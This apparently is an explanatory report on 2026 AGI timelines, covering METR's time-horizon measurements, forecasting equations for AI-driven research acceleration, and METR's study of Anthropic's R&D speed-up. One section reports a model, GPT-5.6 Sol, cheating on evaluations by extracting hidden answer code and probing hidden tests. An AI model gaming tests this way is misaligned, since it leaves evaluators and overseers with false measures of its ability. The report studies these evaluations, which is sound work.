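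Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown. In ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he said every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking its rivals to do the same. Zuckerberg also backed independent evaluators and said Meta had committed most of its computing to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, according to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026).

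Huang told CBS News that "we should go as fast as we can irrespective of anybody else", but without shipping unsafe products. He also put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Only weeks earlier, he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) notes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. At another event, he called safety an engineering matter that gave little reason for a slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

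### Motives and truth

A call for restraint seems more believable than a sales pitch because it appears to go against the company's interests, but how much the company actually sacrifices varies. Musk's entire response was "Dario is right", and he gave up nothing by saying it. OpenAI lost weeks of work when it paused, so the pause is better evidence that its leaders are worried.

A coordinated slowdown might also protect the companies already in front. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposal a cartel. Huang had accused AI labs of stressing security problems because they had security products to sell. The same charge of self-interest applies at least as well to Huang, who sells chips and wants everyone to go faster. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readings of Amodei's essay range from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's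 share sale to a proposal that does not go nearly far enough.

Even if Amodei is completely sincere, that shows only that he believes his forecast. Leaders' views on how fast to develop AI also do not correspond to their views on when AGI will arrive. Huang says AGI has already arrived and wants to go as fast as possible, while Amodei wants to slow down because he thinks models have not yet reached the most dangerous levels of capability.

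Judging forecasts by the forecaster's motives works no better. Altman had much the same commercial interest in January 2025, when he said agents might join the workforce that year, as he did in June, when he expected AI to produce novel insights in 2026. The first forecast was premature and the second seems to have been about right, but anyone who judged them by his motives would have had to treat them alike. His interest is a good reason to discount claims that nobody else can test, such as the intelligence of an unreleased model, but readers don't need to guess at motives when the evidence is public.

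A successful slowdown would make the forecasts harder to judge. Amodei hopes it would provide an extra year or two. If AGI then arrived in 2030, Altman would have missed his January 2029 deadline, but the slowdown might be the only reason. Companies could also blame a slowdown for deadlines they would have missed anyway.

### Playing down the word

Some executives have predicted that AGI will come soon while playing down its importance. Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". A month earlier, as Time also reports, he had guessed that it would arrive sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less". He expected the world to carry on mostly as before, with a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence.

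A modest version of AGI is easier to reach by 2029 but less likely to produce a century of progress in a decade. If AGI changes little at first, the decade of rapid progress can't begin until superintelligence arrives, which Altman said in 2024 was possible in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days from then would be late 2032.

He has not been consistent about this. Two months after predicting that AGI would matter less than people thought, he wrote in *Three Observations* that it would probably make scientific progress much faster and that this effect might surpass everything else. In July 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he went further and said that the singularity had arrived. "Singularity" usually means the point at which machines drive technological change too fast for people to predict or control, and people agree even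 less on how to recognise it than on how to recognise AGI.

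## What measured trends imply about arrival dates

Anyone who wants to extend Altman's "one smooth curve" into the future has to choose what to plot. One common choice is the time horizon, a measure based on the length of the tasks a model can complete, calculated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. If time horizons keep growing at one of the rates METR has measured, a model will be able to complete about half of month-long software tasks between January 2027 and April 2028. Nobody has established how close that would be to AGI.

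### Timing people, then testing models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

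Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The fitting program sets h and b for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number b controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, the curve is a falling S-shape, and p is 80 per cent when t equals h × (1/4)^(1/b).

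For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found an h of 11 hours 59 minutes. The model's 80 per cent horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a b of about 0.6. On this curve, Opus 4.6 has an 82 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 17 per cent chance of completing a 167-hour task. The second figure is an extrapolation, because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work alone, but models usually finish much faster than people do. Nor does a model have an even chance of success on every task at its 50 per cent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the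 rest.

### From minutes to a working week

METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that revision. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the rows above it do not.

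| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
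| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the Mythos figure a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is an update that uses much longer tasks. The Astra figure comes from press coverage of that update and is less precise than the others. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

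Earlier estimates of the doubling time vary. Kwa and colleagues found 207 days for 2019 to early 2025. METR's January revision gave 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, since the old task suite gave 109 days for the period since 2024. The new suite lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend between them steeper.

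### The date of a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose this length partly because new employees often begin to be useful after about a month. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster growth since 2024 continued.

Going from 12 hours to 167 means multiplying by 13.9, which is 3.8 doublings. Starting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026, that takes:

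- about 11 months at 89 days per doubling, or until January 2027;
- about 15 months at four months per doubling, or until May 2027;
- about 26 months at 207 days per doubling, or until April 2028.

Astra provides an early check on these three rates, which predict horizons of about 62, 40 and 24 hours seven months after Opus 4.6. Astra's figure of a working week is about 40 hours, so the four-month rate's prediction was closest, although that figure is rounded and comes from a different set of tasks.

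The slowest rate has already misled at least one careful forecaster. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in March 2026 by someone who had just joined METR, says the long-run trend had implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. It describes its author's forecasts for software engineering as already much too conservative.

### Has progress accelerated?

The dates above depend on whether the faster growth since 2024 is real and will last. The ECI offers a second way to examine this. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can place models on one scale even when they were given different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI puts the rate of improvement since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since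 August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year doubles the horizon every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent figures.

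In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and another built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from the slowest, a single straight line representing steady progress, to the fastest, a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

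A flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to only the early data and measured how far its forecast missed the results of the next six months. Epoch AI then added one data point at a time, repeating the test until it reached the end of the data.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because recent training has not focused on working under its limits, which are five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

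This is good evidence for using the faster rates in coding and mathematics, which dominate the three measures and where programs can easily check answers. It is much weaker evidence about future progress, because on any single measure, several curves that keep bending upwards forecast about as well as the pair of lines. The data fit both a single change of pace in 2024 and continued acceleration.

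Growth could also slow again. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that it will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November update shows no slowdown so far, and METR found that Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

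In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that anyone can measure acceleration. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but AI capability has no such scale. Going from 140 to 150 on the ECI may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 130 to 140. Stretching the top of the scale would turn steady progress into acceleration, even with the same models. Time horizons are easier to picture because they are measured in hours, but going from one hour to two may also be a different sort of improvement from going from 100 to 200.

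### Too few long tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite take people 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. In its March analysis, METR calculated that about 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by the designer of one of the tasks, points out that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of that task and 10 hours for the hard one.

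With so few tasks, a handful of results can move a horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 per cent of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but its original horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the estimate. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's results, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve, which kept it above 50 per cent at longer task lengths.

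Errors like these have a fairly small effect on dates. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. At four months per doubling, that delays the one-month horizon by about three months. The effect would be larger if METR overestimated the length of long tasks in particular, because growth would then look faster than it was. One of the main researchers behind the original paper, writing for METR (2026), accepts that a systematic error in the long tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

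### Three horizons for one model

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways. The last column of the table shows when the horizon would reach one month if it doubled every four months from the June 2026 evaluation.

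| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | October 2027 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | November 2026 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already reached |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring whether a model will do the job it was given, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Since METR used the trend to judge Sol's result, that result can hardly be used to test the trend.

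### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Much real work has none of these features. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. If this holds more widely, messiness delays the arrival of any given ability without slowing the trend.

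OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which draws on the company's records of its own research, allows a rough check on METR's trend. It estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, only a little slower than on METR's tasks, but from a much lower starting point.

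The difference in level may come largely from whom METR timed. On a small set of real software problems at METR, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer 40 hours might therefore take an insider about two to eight. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, Astra's 40-hour figure and OpenAI's figure of about two hours may describe fairly similar abilities.

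Progress looks much slower at higher reliability. The same rough fit gives an 80 per cent horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. Naam, a technology writer, also estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on the ECI are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and argues that the gap is widening.

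Part of this may be due to averaging over very different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeed 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. They often fail at even short coding tasks of this kind, which keeps the 80 per cent horizon low. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the figures understate the progress.

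The November update included work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons vary even more between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to tasks such as self-driving and operating a computer by sight. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At four months per doubling, office work that depends on reading a screen could reach any given horizon about two years after software does.

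### Which horizon would be AGI?

Even perfect measurements would not give a date for AGI unless people agreed on the time horizon and success rate that AGI requires. Kwa and colleagues cite the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most experts, when the experts have a month for the same task, would be better than people at founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries. But Ngo means tasks in general, while METR measures its horizon mainly on software tasks.

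The table below shows how much the choice matters. It again starts from Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A year is twelve 167-hour months, and a career is 40 such years.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | 89 days each | Four months each | 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month, 50 per cent success | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| A month, 80 per cent success | 7.2 | November 2027 | June 2028 | February 2030 |
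| A year, 50 per cent success | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| A career, 50 per cent success | 12.7 | March 2029 | April 2030 | April 2033 |

If the time horizon doubles every four months, the last threshold arrives almost three years after the first. Some jobs would need much more than 80 per cent reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, more than its January suite contained in total. The later dates also assume that growth continues through the constraints on chip and electricity supply expected around 2030.

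It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. METR's tasks involve no conversation with a person, whereas someone working on a three-year project would normally get regular feedback from a manager. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can do such a project with the same feedback, or that it can do it entirely alone. METR says its tasks don't determine which meaning is right.

Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, because no task would be too long for it. A horizon can become infinite by a finite date if its doubling time keeps shrinking, but not if the doubling time stays at four months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 40 months (4 divided by 0.1). Starting in February 2026, the horizon would become infinite in June 2029. If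 each doubling takes only 5 per cent less time, the date moves to October 2032.

The difference between 5 and 10 per cent would be very hard to detect in a few years of noisy measurements. The timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a similar setting, and according to METR, changing it alone can move the model's date for the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

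## How far AI is speeding up AI research

The AI Futures Project's date moves by two decades because nobody knows whether each doubling of the time horizon will come sooner than the last. AI that does AI research is the most likely thing to shorten the doublings. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI probably accounted for most of the difference. There is now fairly good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the speed-up will keep growing by itself.

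### A loop that can grow or fade

A better model makes its developer's research go faster, and faster research produces the next model sooner. Economists who study innovation use a simple equation that shows whether such a loop gathers speed:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the software level, or how much ability a developer gets out of a fixed stock of chips. E is the research effort and c is a constant. The number λ controls how much faster A grows when effort increases. If λ is 0.75, doubling E makes A grow 1.68 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.75). The number β controls how quickly improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 1.41.

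While people do all the research, E rises only when the company hires. With these numbers it would need about 59 per cent more researchers at every doubling of A just to keep the growth rate steady. If AI does all the research, effort rises without any hiring, because software that is twice as good lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

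growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 1.68/1.41, or 1.19, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If λ is only 0.35, each doubling multiplies the rate by 0.90, so doublings take longer and longer even though AI is still improving itself. The growth rate rises whenever λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

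In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues used this equation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to ask whether AI could compress years of AI progress into months or less. The paper has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Its values for λ and β are averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research.

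| Case | λ | β | r | Growth rate after one doubling | After ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers speed | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.19 times | 5.7 times |
| Fades | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.90 times | 0.35 times |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 1.31 times | 15 times |

With the values in the bottom row, each doubling of training efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that better software alone doubles this efficiency every 4.5 months, and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

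The equation cannot be right all the way along that path. The shrinking doubling times add up to 19 months, so A would become infinite only two months after the tenfold mark. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down in the limit. They also note that economists have tested equations of this kind on fields growing by a few per cent a year, far more slowly than A grows here. By the ninth doubling, A would be doubling in about two weeks, whereas a large training run can take three months or more. A company could avoid some of that delay by repeatedly improving a model it had already trained, but nobody knows how much.

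### How good are the estimates?

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

The average λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although one would expect the extra people to duplicate some of each other's work, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. One possible explanation, which they list among the problems, is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce, so some of the improvement attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. In that case, r would be lower in a loop that had to run on a fixed stock of chips.

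Other problems push the estimates in the opposite direction. Most of the estimates leave out gains from post-training and better scaffolding. The model also treats a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs, but many mediocre researchers might never produce what one brilliant researcher would. A further problem, which could bias r either way, is that the number of researchers is estimated by counting paper authors.

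A shortage of automated researchers is unlikely to be the problem. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a full working day. At that rate, OpenAI's models could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that a model as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI would use the chips that now serve its customers for research instead.

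Those researchers would still need chips for their experiments. If a useful experiment takes 1 per cent of the computing in a company's largest training run, and the largest run grows tenfold, each experiment needs ten times as much computing, and a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. More efficient algorithms don't solve this on their own, because they reduce the computing needed for the experiments and the training run in the same proportion. If the shortage of chips held E constant, the growth rate would fall by 29 per cent at every doubling with a β of 0.5.

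It is an open question whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, based on limited data, which suggests that if experiments do have to grow, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. But the scaling-law experiments predicted the results of large runs from much smaller ones, and better methods of extrapolation might make small experiments even more useful. However, researchers may be able to see the value of some discoveries only at full scale.

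The most important threshold would be self-sustaining acceleration, where AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding people and chips. Tom Cunningham and colleagues use the term in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026). Chan and colleagues, citing that paper, conclude that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to reach this threshold but is probably getting close.

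### How much of the work AI does

The simple form of the equation applies only when AI does all the research, so AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI does now. Chan and colleagues note that AI's share of Anthropic's code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent by May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code or technical design.

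These shares are weak evidence about speed. If AI writes 80 per cent of the code and engineers spend all the time they save on checking it, the company is no faster than before. The share can also rise because code has become so easy to produce that people ask for software they would once have done without.

Anthropic has one measure that is closer to speed. It asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware adds that nobody has audited Anthropic's figures, which the company published days after filing to sell shares.

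METR ran a harder test of the same skill, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By the time of the test, contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of them and estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement now takes a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that fail. According to The Decoder, METR gave six models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. Anthropic's models presumably had more inefficiency to remove. AI research contains both kinds of problem, but the contestants' 16 hours per 1 per cent illustrate what β measures.

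### How much faster people work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

It may still imply a large gain. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models of how people divide their time between coding and other work, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the code was as good as before and no more verbose, which is generous for AI-written code. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him.

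People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have a poor record. In a trial in early 2025, METR gave software developers real tasks and allowed AI on some of them. The developers thought AI was making them faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use the AI tools then available. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Losing the people who most valued AI probably made the measured benefit too small. METR (2026) called the new data unreliable, but thought developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026.

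METR (2026) then surveyed people about how much AI had increased the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to multiply that value by 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

Survey answers are also hard to interpret because "four times as productive" can mean several things. Under the strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic should be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The post's author considered a gain that large very unlikely when Anthropic suggested a fourfold figure in April, and said believing it would radically shorten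 his timelines.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal records to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic gave them data on training and computing, test scores for unreleased models, estimates of its models' progress, and interviews with its researchers. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

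METR's main measurement is a 1.9-fold acceleration in progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but says the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Its team had some disagreements about this.

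Including unreleased models makes a real difference to the estimate. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The internal results make it very hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same, though the blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue this.

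### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, "perhaps" about 80 per cent as of October, and thought AI's contribution was growing. If AI caused 80 per cent of the extra speed in a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 and the same 80 per cent, the figure could be between 1.24 and 2.6. The feedback loop depends on this AI-driven part of the acceleration, which is less certain than the total because estimating it requires a guess about causes as well as a measurement.

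The finding about compute weakens the rival explanation that extra compute caused the faster progress. When Mythos Preview appeared, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might have used unusually large amounts of compute, in which case the jump would be temporary. Benjamin Todd also thinks a bigger pretraining run helped. Both could still be right about that one model, but METR had the company's computing records and did not find compute growing fast enough to explain a year of faster progress.

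Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant and that few of its contributions were fully autonomous. Assistance could still explain such a large effect, because a researcher who gets working code in ten minutes instead of a day can try many more ideas, even if AI chooses none of them.

The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff had given half that figure for Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because individual gains in productivity are not the same as gains for the company. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed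 its questions.

Even if every answer were accurate, 12-fold gains on some tasks could mean a much smaller gain overall. If AI made 45 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only 1.7 times as fast. The unchanged part might include waiting for experiments to finish, deciding what to try next, and getting colleagues to share computing chips.

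### Could the benchmarks be misleading?

METR acknowledges that its index may exaggerate the real improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Developers can train directly on such tasks, and Forecasting AI Futures suggested that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for the tests in its own index. Ramez Naam's comparison of ECI-based estimates with real work, described in the previous section, is a reason to take this seriously. If he is right, part of the doubled pace reflects higher test scores without a matching improvement in real work.

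METR thinks the baseline may also be misleading, because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A return to normal would then look like an acceleration. On the other hand, the estimate is an average since October 2025, so if AI's contribution has grown during that time, the pace at the end of the period was above the average.

METR also looked for obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that might slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of important ones. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the study.

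The study cannot show whether the loop would sustain itself. Anthropic was adding chips throughout, and a test of this would need to separate the effect of more chips from that of better AI. A company could also get a lasting 1.7-fold boost from good assistants even if r were below 1. In the equation, AI's help would then raise the growth rate once, and diminishing returns would slowly lower it again.

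### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could disclose the redactions and which of its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

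Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap. That concern is reasonable if the findings are right, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from seeing how METR reached the 80 per cent figure.

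Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

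METR has little to gain from a high estimate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress, but its own published estimate was lower than METR's.

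### Anthropic's own figures

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had also become less confident in this judgment, because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests, which could no longer detect improvement.

The private version was closer to METR's later finding. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". A reader of the public version would probably have pictured something well short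 of a doubling.

Anthropic's estimate remained cautious in September. According to thezvi, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of at least 1.5. Because Anthropic's estimate is only a minimum, it is compatible with METR's figure.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains thresholds for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger study, agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the larger study, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

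McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy. That analysis would be most useful if it included a breakdown of how much of the acceleration came from people, chips and AI, which METR could not publish.

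### The forecast of November 2026

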